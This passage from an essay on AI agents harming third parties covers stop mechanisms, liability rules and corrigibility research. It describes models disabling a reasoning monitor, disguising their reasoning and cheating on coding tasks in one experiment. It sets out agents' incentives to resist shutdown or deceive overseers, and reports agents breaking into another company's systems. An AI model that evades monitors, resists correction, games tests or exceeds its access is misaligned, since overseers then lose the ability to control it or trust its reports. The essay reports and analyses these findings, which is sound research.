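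The database contains only what people reported, so these figures largely leave out harms that nobody noticed or that somebody quietly prevented. A case can also count as "no stop" even though somebody acted. In 2016 a security robot ran into a small child in a Californian shopping mall, and the mall withdrew its robots within days. This counts as no stop because the collision was already over.

Before Perez resolved their differences, the two models agreed in 80% of incidents on what had stopped the system, but in only 60% on whether a stop was feasible. He rechecked 24 cases on which they had agreed, chosen because they were difficult or important, and changed five. The models were even less consistent about how autonomous a system was, so the finding on agentic systems is among the weakest.

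The legal share also depends on the instructions' convention of treating deepfakes and similar content spread through platforms as a legal gap, on the ground that the main thing missing was a duty to remove them. Perez calculates that if the disputed cases settled by this convention counted as technical, the overall legal share would fall from 80% to 68%. The models also cited the convention in many cases where they agreed, so the share probably depends on it more than this calculation shows. The convention matters less for the economic harms closest to the tenant's.

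The law does little to fill the gap. Perez examined forty laws, standards and company frameworks on AI. Seven contain a binding requirement to stop anything, and only three of those, from the EU, South Korea and Vietnam, are aimed at systems in operation. In the EU, the power to stop a running system belongs to the deployer and the human overseer. Perez observes that older safety rules for escalators and railways relied on bystanders, but AI rules have largely dropped them as a source of knowledge.

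### Should anyone affected be able to press stop?

Early on 27 February 2026, Steven McCluskey fell at the foot of an escalator in a station near Boston. His clothing caught in the steps and tightened around his throat. For more than twenty minutes riders passed him, and a few briefly tried to pull him free, but nobody pressed the marked stop button. An employee finally stopped the escalator, and he died ten days later. The transit authority then ran a campaign about the buttons. When the same escalator trapped another rider in July, somebody used the stop button within about two minutes, though two incidents can't prove that the campaign worked. The first incident shows that a stop button that anyone can press may still go unused.

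Anyone may press an escalator's stop button because the danger is plain to see and stopping is generally safe, but a sudden halt can throw riders off their feet. Washington's transit authority once avoided publicising its buttons for fear of pranksters, and put up prominent signs only after an escalator strangled a rider. People also misuse passenger alarms on trains. Perez cites a British operator that counted 219 deliberate misuses in 2018, which caused over 4,100 minutes of delay.

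A universal stop button suits an AI agent less well. The tenant can see one notice but not the rest of the agent's work. If each of the 1,000 challenges a day imagined earlier for the software company halted all its agents, they would stop about every ninety seconds, and thousands of tenants would wait for repairs because of other people's rent disputes.

Stopping an AI system can disrupt users the order wasn't meant to affect, as happened in June 2026. The US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its models. The company couldn't sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone, and full access didn't return until 1 July. Perez recommends that emergency orders identify the activity to be stopped, limit disruption to other users, give reasons, expire unless renewed, and state the conditions for starting again.

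A better arrangement for the landlord's agent could work like the passenger alarm on a train. On current trains, pulling the alarm at a platform applies the brakes. Between stations, it alerts the driver, who decides whether to stop there or continue to the next platform, where people can get out safely. Similarly, a tenant's challenge could automatically pause that tenant's own notice, once per notice and for a fixed period, and alert someone with authority to halt the agent more widely. California has a similar rule for oil refineries, where any employee may recommend a shutdown and the qualified operator in charge may order one.

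A person who raises an alert has to get an answer. In 2013 passengers on a smoke-filled London Underground train pulled the alarm, saw little sign that anyone had noticed, and climbed out onto the track. A tenant who objects to an eviction notice and hears nothing may likewise pack and leave, even though the notice is on hold.

Misuse of a limited pause is manageable because each challenge has the tenant's name on it and the tenant still owes rent while the notice is on hold. Fines for mistaken challenges would frighten honest tenants most, so it is better to punish only fraud, such as forging a bank statement. A tenant who knows the notice is right will sometimes delay the landlord by a few weeks, and the landlord has to accept that delay.

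In one field, American law already gives affected people something close to the power to order a stop themselves. Under the TAKE IT DOWN Act of 2025, a person shown in an intimate image published without consent can require a platform to remove it within 48 hours, without going to court. Removing one private picture rarely harms anyone else, so a quick stop on request makes sense. Pausing one notice also rarely harms others, but halting the agent is more likely to.

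### Who pays

Suppose the mistake has cost the tenant 6,000 euros by the time everyone admits it. The software company, as provider, blames the landlord's one-line instruction. The landlord, as deployer, blames the software and the manager who was using it that day. The manager says the screen showed two missing payments. The screening service says it only recorded what it received, and the developer of the underlying language model knows nothing about the building. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) calls this the many-hands problem. It argues that agents widen the differences in what model providers, system providers and deployers know, and that duties to disclose information don't adequately solve the problem.

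A court could divide the loss by fault, assigning, say, 3,000 euros to the software company, 2,000 to the landlord and 1,000 to the screening service. If each owes only its share, the tenant has to prove three cases, and loses half the money if the software company is bankrupt. If each is liable for the whole, the tenant can claim 6,000 euros from the landlord, who then recovers 4,000 from the others.

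The second rule suits an entitlement better, because the tenant already knows who the landlord is. The rule is hard on a small landlord if the software company can't pay, but he, unlike the tenant, chose the software and could have insured against its mistakes. The manager is still answerable to the landlord, but that is for the two of them to settle. The software company might exclude its liability in its terms of service, which would leave the landlord to pay everything and give the company less reason to fix the matching. The tenant should therefore be able to claim directly from the company as well.

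The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, already works this way. Under Article 82, organisations involved in the same unlawful processing and responsible for the damage are each liable for all of it, and can recover shares from one another. But the tenant must show that somebody broke the GDPR, and a wrong notice doesn't prove that.

New rules on defective products would remove part of the burden. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) makes manufacturers liable for harm from defective products regardless of fault, and counts software and AI systems as products. The directive applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026, according to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). Courts can order companies to disclose evidence in an understandable form. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, courts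 can also presume that a product was defective or that the defect caused the damage. Several companies can be liable for the same damage.

Not all member states are ready. Less than four months before the deadline, Reed Smith counted three that had passed the necessary laws and twelve that had drafts. Germany's parliament passed its law in October, according to *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026). Januschewsky (2026), in *Neue Produkthaftung*, reported on 4 December that Austria's government had still not put a bill before parliament.

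The Directive would do little for the tenant in any case. It covers damage to property, the loss or corruption of data, and injury, including medically recognised psychological harm. A tenant whom the notice made ill might have a claim. But the Directive doesn't seem to cover the losses that office software is most likely to cause, such as the tenant's moving costs, lost deposit and higher rent elsewhere, or the applicant's lost flat.

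The European Commission proposed a separate directive on AI liability in 2022, which might have covered more, but withdrew it in 2025. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes an October 2026 debate in the European Parliament in which Socialists and Greens asked for new liability rules and the centre-right replied that the AI Act was enough. The Act isn't enough for the tenant, because its rights to complain and to get an explanation provide no compensation.

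In the United States, Stanciuc reports, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, suggested a liability framework for companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks on their own after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face was an affected party, but unlike the tenant, it could stop the intrusion on its own servers. The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill introduced in the House of Representatives in July 2026, would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order developers to limit or shut down a system after a serious incident. Third parties already harmed would still have to seek compensation some other way.

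Connecticut has come closer to addressing compensation. From 2027 to 2030 it will let up to five independent organisations assess whether AI models meet standards for reducing risk. Perez explains that people can use the resulting evidence only in certain private lawsuits over personal injury or property damage. A tenant who lost a home but suffered neither would still have to sue the landlord under ordinary housing law, using the bank statement as the main evidence.

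## Corrigibility compared with the claims of affected people

When the landlord accepts that the tenant paid, he tells the agent to withdraw the notice and to stop sending others like it. He assumes the agent will obey, but a more capable agent might not. Since 2015, AI safety researchers have used "corrigibility" to mean the disposition to accept correction or shutdown from those authorised to order it. The tenant has no such authority. Corrigibility might protect the tenant indirectly, by letting the landlord correct the agent on the tenant's behalf, or it might only make the agent more obedient to the landlord.

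### Why an agent might resist

*Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) calls an AI system corrigible if it "cooperates with what its creators regard as a corrective intervention". Such a system would cooperate even if its creators were wrong to think the change an improvement, and even if the change were bad for everyone else.

An agent can resist changes to its goal without having a survival instinct. Suppose the landlord's agent has the single goal of collecting as much rent as possible, and the landlord wants to change the goal so that it also includes avoiding wrongful notices. The agent would then collect slightly less rent, which is a loss under its current goal. If it is capable enough to foresee that loss, it has a reason to prevent the change.

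Soares and colleagues list four things that a corrigible agent does. It tolerates, and preferably helps with, its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off. It doesn't deceive or manipulate them. It repairs safety measures, such as an off switch, when they break, or at least reports the fault. It also preserves the programmers' ability to correct it when it creates other agents, so an agent that handles a landlord's advertising wouldn't hand the work to a helper that ignored his instructions. An agent could do all of this and still lie to tenants every day, because the conditions concern only the programmers.

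The paper then turns to a simpler problem, which is how to design a goal for an agent with a shutdown button. The goal should meet five conditions:

1. The agent shuts down when somebody presses the button.
2. It has no incentive to stop anyone from pressing the button.
3. It has no incentive to press the button itself or to get somebody else to press it.
4. It has an incentive to create other agents only if they also obey shutdown commands.
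5. Otherwise, it pursues its normal goal.

The obvious method is to reward the agent for shutting down on request, but the right size of reward is hard to find. Suppose finishing its work is worth 10 points to the agent, and there is a 50% chance that somebody will press the shutdown button. The agent can change that chance to 10% or 90% by deceiving people, but the effort this takes reduces the value of finishing the work to 9 points. The table shows how many points the agent can expect.

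| Reward for shutting down | Leaves people alone | Deceives them into not pressing | Deceives them into pressing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 7.0 | 8.5 | 4.5 |
| 10 | 10.0 | 9.1 | 9.9 |
| 15 | 12.5 | 9.6 | 14.4 |

With a reward of 4, the agent does best by protecting itself from the button. With a reward of 15, it does best by getting itself shut down, perhaps by doing something alarming. It has no reason to interfere only when shutting down is worth as much as carrying on. Soares and colleagues showed that this balance works in a simple case, but they knew of no goal that met all five conditions. They also doubted that penalties for deception would help, comparing them to a refrigerating element added to a toaster that burns bread, because the agent would look for ways to influence people that the penalties didn't cover.

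### Two recent proposals

*Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2026) describes a method that meets four of the five conditions, and extends it to agents that create other agents. Designers first let the agent refuse any update without penalty, so that it has no reason to prevent updates in other ways. They then score each action as though the agent would refuse, and add a small bonus if it accepts.

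Suppose an agent would earn 10 points for going straight to its target and refusing to shut down on the way, 9 for taking a detour to disable the shutdown signal, and 5 for going straight there and accepting a shutdown. Under the new scoring, the third option earns 10 plus the bonus, so it is now the best. The agent must also choose each action for its immediate score, which already includes the action's predicted later effects. Otherwise it would have a reason to protect its future scores from an update.

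Hudson tried the idea on three language models, using coding tasks that they could pass only by cheating. The instructions warned that a monitor would read the models' reasoning and shut them down if it detected an intention to cheat. When the models knew they could disable the monitor, they did so 73% of the time. When the instructions described the transformed goal, that fell to 1%, and attempts to disguise their reasoning fell from about 17% to almost nothing. But the models still cheated about 92% of the time.

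The experiment changed only the models' instructions, so it doesn't show what training would achieve, but it does show that accepting correction is different from behaving well. An agent that accepts correction could keep sending wrongful notices until the landlord found out and intervened. Hudson acknowledges that an agent may do significant damage before anyone requests an update.

Potham and Harms (2025), in *Corrigibility as a Singular Target*, propose making corrigibility an AI system's only ultimate aim. The system would act only to help a designated principal understand, guide and correct it. They suspect such a system would become more corrigible as it improved, because it would look for better ways to give its principal control. Their paper is a research plan and reports no experiments.

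The paper includes labeled short stories for teaching a model corrigibility. In one story, the principal orders the agent to throw away all the food in the pantry, and the agent gives the unexpired cans to a food bank. In another, the agent refuses to write a pamphlet denying the Holocaust. Potham and Harms label both as failures because the agent is pursuing something other than its principal's power to direct it.

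They give outsiders some consideration. For example, they say an agent fetching coffee should check that nobody will be upset if it takes the cup. But they regard "balancing concerns from multiple stakeholders" as a distracting association that models have with the word "corrigibility", and leave most of the protection of outsiders to human institutions. They suggest certifying and auditing principals, holding them liable, and building in technical limits on certain harmful actions.

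Keeping the agent's aim this narrow is sensible because an agent that weighs everybody's interests might conclude that its principal is wrong and resist for the general good. If it has weighed those interests badly, nobody can stop it. Nayebi (2026) calls corrigibility a more "universally neutral" target than specifying all of human value. It is neutral between values, since landlords of any outlook can use an off switch, but it gives a landlord who has the switch an advantage over a tenant who doesn't.

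### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models an agent that aims to do what is best for its principal but doesn't know exactly what that is. The agent can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the principal to approve or stop it.

Suppose an action is worth +10 to the principal with probability 0.6 and −8 with probability 0.4. The agent knows only these odds, while the principal knows which case it is.

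acting at once = 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−8) = 2.8

switching off = 0

deferring = 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6

Deferring is best because the principal stops the action whenever it would harm them. Deferring beats acting at once by 3.2, the expected loss that the principal prevents. The agent therefore has no reason to disable its off switch. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that an agent has a positive incentive to defer whenever the principal chooses rationally and the agent thinks the action could turn out either well or badly.

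The principal also has to be competent. If this principal made the wrong choice 40% of the time, deferring would be worth only 2.32, and the agent would do better to act without asking. The break-even point is an error rate of about 35%. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, where the car shouldn't let the toddler switch it off. A landlord who relies on a faulty rent account could also make many mistakes. Hearing from tenants would give him better information, which could make deferring to him more worthwhile, at least if he wants to know who has paid.

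Now add an outsider who loses 20 whenever the principal gains 10, and loses nothing otherwise.

| Case | Probability | Effect on the principal | Effect on the outsider | The principal says |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good for the principal | 0.6 | +10 | −20 | Go |
| Bad for the principal | 0.4 | −8 | 0 | Stop |

The principal still says go in the good case, and the agent still defers, because it counts only the principal's gains. The principal expects to gain 6, as before, but the outsider expects to lose 12, so together they expect to lose 6. An agent that counted both people equally would switch itself off, since their combined result is negative in either case. The off switch works perfectly, but no player in the game can object on the outsider's behalf.

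A kind principal might protect the outsider. If the principal cared about the outsider's losses at least half as much as their own, the action would no longer be worth taking. The outsider would then be safe for as long as the principal cared that much, like the tenants in the well-supervised building. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also suggest that the human in the game could, at the extreme, represent the whole human race. The outsider's loss would then count, but all of humanity can't press a switch, so some people would have to decide for the rest. They leave the effect of adding a second human to future work.

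Giving the outsider an off switch as well would go too far, because the outsider would stop the action whenever the principal gained from it, even if the principal had a right to the gain. A tenant who really has stopped paying may also lose more from an eviction than the landlord gains. The game measures gains and losses but not what people owe each other, so a reviewer would need other information to decide whether to uphold the outsider's objection.

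### Systems that are correctable, answerable, both or neither

An AI system is correctable if the people who control it can stop or change it. The landlord's present software is correctable because it has no means of resisting him, so its disposition hardly matters. Corrigibility becomes important when an agent can resist. A system is "answerable" if somebody owes the people it affects a review and a remedy.

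| | Answerable to the people it affects | Not answerable to them |
|---|---|---|
| **Correctable by its controllers** | Benefits software that the agency can switch off, with an appeal that claimants can win | A secret sentencing tool that courts can restrict but defendants can't examine |
| **Not correctable by its controllers** | An agent that ignores its owner's orders to stop, although the owner hears complaints and pays for the harm | An agent that has copied itself to computers its owner can't reach, and whose owner ignores complaints |

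The sentencing tool, COMPAS, appears in a second paper by Tony Rost, who earlier questioned whether people could contest the decisions of a superintelligent system. In *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, Rost (2026) rated six arrangements for governing technology separately for corrigibility and non-domination. Rost applies "corrigibility" to institutions, asking whether an outside body has enough authority to correct or halt the system. Non-domination, which comes from Pettit's theory, depends on whether affected people can effectively contest decisions.

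| Arrangement | Corrigibility | Non-domination |
|---|---|---|
| Sentencing tools in US courts | Adequate | Strained |
| US regulation of AI medical devices | Strong | Adequate |
| EU AI Act | Adequate | Strained |
| International nuclear inspections, as a model for AI | Strained | Strained |
| UK AI Security Institute | Failing | Strained |
| AI companies' voluntary commitments | Strained | Failing |

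Corrigibility gets the better rating in four rows. American courts have limited COMPAS to an advisory role, and several jurisdictions have restricted or withdrawn tools of this kind. But a defendant can't inspect the model or contest the data it uses, except through an ordinary appeal. The US medical regulator can recall a device, but a patient who doesn't understand the device's reasoning can't dispute it. The UK institute is the exception, because it tests advanced models but can't block a model's release or make a company change it.

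Rost suggests that the ratings diverge because a regulator can order a shutdown without understanding a system, but people must understand what it is doing to them before they can contest it. That seems too pessimistic about factual errors, which a tenant with a bank statement could contest without understanding the agent. Even for COMPAS, Rost thinks ordinary administrative law could give defendants better ways to contest the scores. The ratings are one person's judgments of six cases, and Rost presents the pattern as a hypothesis. They are still useful for showing that one arrangement can do well on correction and badly on contestation.

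### Could a right replace corrigibility?

Strong rights for affected people would increase the demand for corrigibility, though somebody who distrusts AI companies might hope they would make it unnecessary. If landlords had to compensate every tenant they wronged, they would probably choose better-behaved agents. But the shutdown problem would still need solving, because a landlord who has to pay for an agent's mistakes has good reason to want an agent he can correct.

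Rights are also weak against an agent that deceives its principal. Suppose the tenant wins, the landlord tells the agent to change how it matches payments, and the agent falsely reports that it has done so. The tenant's claim is against the landlord, who believes he has complied. The next tenant can challenge the next notice, but an agent that deceives the landlord could also falsify the log a reviewer would consult. The entitlement depends on reliable records and on people who can do what they promise, and an incorrigible agent could undermine both.

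### Ordering a correction that nobody can make

It is tempting to conclude that the entitlement presupposes corrigibility:

1. The entitlement includes a claim that somebody stop or change an agent that is acting wrongly.
2. Nobody can have a duty to do the impossible.
3. If nobody can correct an agent, stopping or changing it is impossible.
4. Therefore people can have this claim only where somebody can correct the agent.

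The argument holds for the agent's future conduct, but it doesn't cover everything the tenant is owed. Without the agent's help, the landlord can withdraw the notice by letter, call the screening service and pay for the tenant's losses.

It also doesn't excuse a landlord who knowingly uses an agent that nobody can stop. A driver whose brakes fail can't stop at a crossing, but may have been wrong to set out with faulty brakes. Similarly, the landlord had a duty not to give the agent control over people's homes until somebody had checked that he could stop it. The tenants can have a claim to that precaution before anything goes wrong.

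The argument shows only that an agent must be correctable, which it can be without being corrigible. A landlord can stop simple software whatever its disposition, and he could keep a more capable agent away from the controls that would let it resist. But Soares and colleagues warned that people might find it very difficult to correct a sufficiently capable system without its cooperation. For systems like that, an affected person's claim to have the agent stopped would depend on its corrigibility.

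### More power for whoever gives the orders

Suppose the landlord decides to evict everyone who has complained about damp. A human manager might refuse or warn the tenants, but with a perfectly obedient AI agent he needs nobody else's cooperation. Corrigibility could therefore give him more power over the tenants. Hudson worries about a similar problem on a larger scale, that somebody might update an AI system to serve "limited private interests", and concludes that it matters who may send updates and which updates they may make.

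Tenants would not necessarily be better off with an agent that resisted the landlord. Such an agent might protect them, but it might also evict them all, and a court couldn't stop it by giving orders to the landlord. If the agent is corrigible, a court can control it through the landlord. Corrigibility therefore also gives more power to anyone who can hold the landlord to account. Where tenants have no enforceable claims, there may be no one who can, and the landlord keeps all the extra power. Giving tenants claims against him is a better response than making the agent harder to correct, which would leave them dependent on the agent's goals instead of his.

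An agent can also refuse an order without resisting correction. It might tell the landlord that it won't send retaliatory notices, and still let him switch it off or let the software company retrain it. The four conditions in *Corrigibility* seem to allow this. A landlord who wanted the notices sent would have to write them himself or persuade the company to change the agent, which would take time and leave evidence. Potham and Harms would object that a principal's commands are part of the power to correct, so even one refusal weakens that power. Open refusal does reduce the principal's control, but the principal can still stop the agent, and the tenants gain some protection against plainly unlawful orders.

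### When everyone is affected

The case for giving corrigibility priority is strongest when an advanced AI system could escape human control and kill most people on Earth. Everyone would be affected, but a right to review and remedy after the event would be worthless, because hardly anyone would be left to bring a challenge and no court could put things right. Somebody must be able to stop the system in time, and for that purpose, whether the off switch works matters much more than who presses it.

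Everyone's interest in survival is serious enough to support a claim in advance, but not a personal veto. If one person in a million objected to a system on a given day, there would be about 8,000 objections worldwide. If any one of them could stop the system, the most cautious person would decide for everybody, including patients waiting for a treatment it might help to find. People would have to exercise this claim through a public body that could inspect and halt a system and was accountable to them.

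Affected people could still have individual claims to know what risks a developer is taking and why, and to have someone independent check those risks. These would be claims in Feinberg's "manifesto sense" until a particular body had the duty to honour them. Rost's assessment of AI companies' voluntary commitments found that affected people had no way to contest decisions to release the most capable models. In June 2026 the US government forced Anthropic to restrict two of its models, but a government's power to intervene is different from a claim that members of the public can bring.

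In November 2026 Sam Altman and Greg Brockman wrote in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* that keeping people in control is a reason to limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. "People" could mean everybody or only the few who run the system. If six executives could reliably shut down a superintelligent system, people would be in control of it in the narrow sense. Altman and Brockman ask for more than that, since they also mention individual agency and preventing a concentration of power, neither of which a working off switch would provide by itself.

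### When affected people disagree

Suppose the applicant proves that the debt in the screening report is someone else's. By then the landlord has promised the flat to a second applicant, who has given up her old home. Giving the flat to the first applicant would correct the wrong but harm the second applicant, who did nothing to cause it.

When instructions conflict, corrigibility is easier to apply than the claims of affected people, because a developer can rank the principals in advance and affected people have no such ranking. For example, if an AI agent letting a flat obeyed whichever of two applicants had written most recently, it would keep switching its offer between them for as long as they kept writing.

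However, both applicants can have a review even though only one can have the flat. Claims to a hearing conflict only over the reviewer's time, even when the results that people want are incompatible. The reviewer should hear the second applicant before deciding, because the first applicant's remedy would take away her home. She has standing for the same reason the tenant's children did.

Adding up gains and losses isn't enough to settle the dispute. In the off-switch game, the principal gains 10 from the action and the outsider loses 20. If a third person also gained 15, the total would be +5, though the outsider would still lose 20. If the total decided the matter, a landlord could evict a tenant who had paid the rent whenever another family wanted the flat badly enough. The reviewer should first establish the facts and what each person has a right to, so that the tenant who paid keeps the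 flat however much the other family wants it.

Deciding between the two applicants is harder, since neither had a right to the flat at the start and both now have a fair complaint. It is reasonable to compare what each would lose. If the second applicant would have nowhere to live and the first can stay with a relative until spring, the second should probably keep the flat. The first should get a corrected record, compensation and perhaps the next vacancy. This remedy is incomplete, but a fuller one would be unfair to the second applicant.

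Research on corrigibility has so far done little to address the claims of affected people. Potham and Harms list conflicts between stakeholders among the tests they would like to run, and leave systems with several principals to later research.

### Whose correction the developers recognise

OpenAI's Model Spec of October 2026 has a new section on human oversight. According to KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), models should remain correctable, make mistakes and risks visible, and not get around monitoring, correction or shutdown. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, adds that they should report any sign that oversight has failed and say when they disagree with a decision. These requirements are close to corrigibility as Soares and colleagues described it, with room for open disagreement.

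The chain of command is essentially unchanged. OpenAI explained in March 2026 that models should follow it even when some people disagree with the result. If the company trained models to choose which instructions to obey based on its own view of what is good for society, it would be deciding moral questions for everyone. This is a good reason not to let the agent decide between the tenant and the landlord, but it doesn't justify denying the tenant a hearing before a person.

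The new version lists three sources of risk: failures that begin with the model, harmful instructions from users or developers, and manipulation by third parties. A fraudster could manipulate the landlord's agent by writing to it and pretending to be a tenant, but an honest tenant's email reaches the agent through the same channel.

OpenAI also moved the principle of controlling and communicating side effects from the root level, which nobody outside the company can override, to the user level. Mowshowitz regretted the change, but passed on an AI model's assessment that it made no difference in practice. Effects on tenants are side effects of the landlord's instructions, and the landlord can now relax the precaution. Some root-level protection remains for outsiders, including an emphasis on not exposing private information or breaking the law. These rules limit what the landlord can instruct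 the agent to do, but they don't let the tenant instruct it.

Mowshowitz's main contrast between the Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution is that OpenAI relies on principles and rules of action while Anthropic emphasises character and virtue. The emphasis on character might serve the tenant better in cases that no rule covers, such as two payments with the wrong flat number. Rules have a different advantage for outsiders, because a tenant can show that an agent broke a published rule but would find it very hard to prove that it had shown poor character. But rules help only if the models follow them, and OpenAI says that its models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec".

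The two companies thus differ more over how a model should make decisions than over who may correct it. Neither treats the tenant as a principal, and doing so would be a mistake, because two tenants with opposite complaints could then give the agent opposite orders.

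## What the entitlement would require of general-purpose AI agents

If the tenant can't give the agent orders, any claim has to be against the people who run it, and they have to set the agent up so that they can honour it. The tenant has to know that software sent the notice, say which action is in dispute, see what the agent relied on, reach somebody who must answer, and get the damage repaired, so a complaints address isn't enough. If each step works for nine people in ten, and the failures are unrelated, only about 59% of people get through all five. A checkpoint before the agent acts and a pause once somebody objects would limit the harm in the meantime.

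### Saying that an AI acted, and for whom

If the notice names the landlord and says that software matched the payments, the tenant may guess that the wrong flat number caused the trouble.

*How to Count AIs* (2026) describes two ways of identifying an agent. A "thin" identity links the agent's actions to the human responsible for them. A "thick" identity ties the agent itself to a lasting identifier that reflects a coherent set of goals, so that the law could hold the AI liable. The tenant needs only a thin identity, because the claim is against the landlord. The tenant therefore doesn't have to establish where one agent ends and another begins, which can be hard. One of the paper's cases involved dozens of models, instances, agents and subagents.

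Agents that deal with strangers often lack even a thin identity. In *Law at the Speed of AI*, Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) note that current protocols can show that an agent exists and had technical permission to act, but not who is legally responsible for it. They propose a registry that ties every agent to an identified legal person. The landlord can manage without a registry because signing his letters is enough to identify him. A registry would be more useful to a letting agency that receives fifty messages a minute from an agent nobody admits to owning, but owners who hide are also the least likely to register their agents.

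The notice also has to reach the people an action affects. A rule requiring agents to identify themselves to whoever they write to would have informed the screening service but not the tenant. Landlords in the European Union have had little official help with such questions. Nannini and colleagues report that, as of early 2026, the EU's AI Office had published no guidance specifically on agents.

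### A number for the action and a record to go with it

In the earlier example, the software company's agents take a million actions a day, so a complaint with no more detail than "your notice is wrong" would take a long time to trace. *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) describes the problem from both sides. The affected party can see what an agent did and which accounts it used, but not which company's model it ran on. The vendor has detailed logs for every account, but no quick way to match an outsider's report to one of the many sessions running at the time.

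Technical expertise doesn't solve this. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, Hugging Face had no standard way to identify OpenAI from the traffic and ask it to intervene. OpenAI had separately noticed odd activity in one of its own evaluations, but the source became clear only when the two investigations connected. *Who Owns This Agent?* calls for a protocol that would let a vendor quickly look up the source of activity an outsider has observed. It also notes that human attackers are just as hard to trace.

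The landlord could more easily print a reference number on the notice. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends identifiers that distinguish one running copy of an agent from another and link each copy to its principals. These help an investigator find which copy failed, but the tenant needs a number for the action itself, because the same copy may have sent both the notice and a message about the boiler. The report to the screening service should include the same number, so that if the landlord withdraws the notice, the service can find the report based on the same mistake.

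Companies can pass the reference number to each other only if their systems have a field for it, which depends on shared technical standards. *Agentic AI* illustrates how much such standards can decide with the example of a new interface for Chrome extensions, announced by Google in 2019, that restricted how ad blockers could work without banning any of them. A protocol with no field for a reference number could similarly hinder complaints, even if nobody had decided to do so. The standards for agents are still new enough to change. In November 2025, the second update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) considered it too early to say whether schemes for agent identities and audit logs would work at scale, and mentioned cost and tampering among the difficulties.

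The tenant also needs a record an ordinary person can use. A developer's log may list every page the agent opened and every command it issued. Shi and DiFranzo call this a trace and distinguish it from accountability evidence. Accountability evidence connects an action to the authority behind it, the person responsible, and a procedure that can change the result. They would give an affected person a short extract showing the action that involved them, the authority claimed for it, the responsible organisation, and a way to get the action corrected.

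The extract should also state the facts the agent relied on. A tenant who reads "The account shows no payment labelled flat 23 for March or April" knows what to look for on the bank statement. Shi and DiFranzo would tie every version of the record to the same identifier, so that a later explanation can't depart from what happened.

### Checkpoints for other people's losses

Suppose a landlord's AI agent asks for approval before any step that could cost the landlord more than 100 euros. It asks before placing a 150-euro advertisement. But it sends a tenant a termination notice without asking, because withdrawing a mistaken notice would cost the landlord only a stamp, even though the notice could cost the tenant 20,000 euros. If the rule counted everyone's losses, the notice would also need approval, and it would exceed the limit by far more than the advertisement does.

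Shi and DiFranzo suggest sorting an agent's actions into classes, such as reading, reversible edits, messages to outsiders, payments and changes that are hard to undo. The documentation would state what permission each class needs and where the agent pauses. Permissions should also name people as well as resources, since access to a shared calendar doesn't authorise an agent to cancel a colleague's meeting. Similarly, the landlord's login lets the agent report any of his tenants to the screening service, but "Deal with the late rent" doesn't clearly authorise it to damage anybody's record.

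The checkpoint has to come before the action and show what the action would do. A manager who sees "Proceed with 2 items?" will probably click yes. The prompt "End a family's tenancy over two missing payments?" at least shows the manager what is at stake.

### Someone to answer, a pause and a repair

The letter's reply address should reach someone whose job is to answer. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends assigning accountability to roles in advance, so that nobody has to find a single decisive actor after something goes wrong. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* observes that no legal regime yet divides responsibility among everyone in the chain, from the model's provider to the human reviewer. It warns that the reviewer can become a "moral crumple zone", the researcher Elish's term for a person who absorbs the blame for a system's failure. The record should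 therefore show what was on the manager's screen, and the landlord shouldn't make the manager the contact just for clicking "approve". The tenant must also be able to reach the contact without an account in the landlord's software.

The reference number also helps to pause one notice without halting the whole agent, because it identifies which action to hold.

Repair is easiest to plan before the agent starts work. Shi and DiFranzo propose that developers state, for each class of action, whether anyone can reverse it, pause it or compensate for it. The agent should also keep a list of everyone it told about the missing rent, because the landlord can't correct a report if he doesn't know who has it.

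### What corrigibility and human approval already supply

A landlord might think that he has most of this already if his agent accepts correction and a manager approves its work.

| Requirement | Does a corrigible agent supply it? | Does a human in the loop supply it? |
|---|---|---|
| Notice to the affected person | No | No, only the approver learns of the action |
| A number for the action | No | No |
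| A record the person can use | No, though the agent won't hide its actions from the landlord | No, though there may be a note of who approved |
| A checkpoint based on effects on others | No, though the agent will respect one that the landlord sets | Yes, if the approver sees the right actions and the right facts |
| A contact who must answer | No | Only if the approver also has to deal with complaints |
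| A pause after a challenge | Partly, because the agent obeys an order to pause | No, because the approver acts before the challenge |
| A route to repair | Partly, because the landlord can change what the agent does next | No |

Corrigibility helps most after the landlord has decided to act, and human approval helps most before the agent acts. Neither gives the tenant a way to get a bank statement to someone who must consider it. A conscientious landlord might voluntarily provide the rest of what the entitlement requires, but his tenants, like those in the well-supervised building who hope for a friendly letter, couldn't demand it.

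### An audit of 63 public documents

Shi and DiFranzo examined what the public can find out about these arrangements. They collected 63 documents published since 2020: 46 research papers and 17 other sources, such as technical documentation, engineering notes and governance frameworks. They recorded how clearly each document described various functions of an AI agent.

| Function | Clear | Partial | Unclear | Absent |
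|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool use | 40 | 15 | 8 | 0 |
| Traces or monitoring | 37 | 23 | 3 | 0 |
| Effects on third parties | 30 | 15 | 18 | 0 |
| Limits on authority | 17 | 38 | 8 | 0 |
| Handing a problem to a person | 7 | 43 | 10 | 3 |
| Checkpoints | 6 | 40 | 12 | 4 |
| Independent checking | 4 | 36 | 20 | 2 |
| Recovery | 2 | 38 | 20 | 2 |
| Contestability | 1 | 28 | 31 | 3 |

Three rows add up to 62 because the function didn't apply to one document. A function was "clear" if the document gave explicit evidence of it and enough detail to recognise its role, "partial" if the document mentioned it but left it vague, and "absent" if the document itself showed that the function was relevant but missing.

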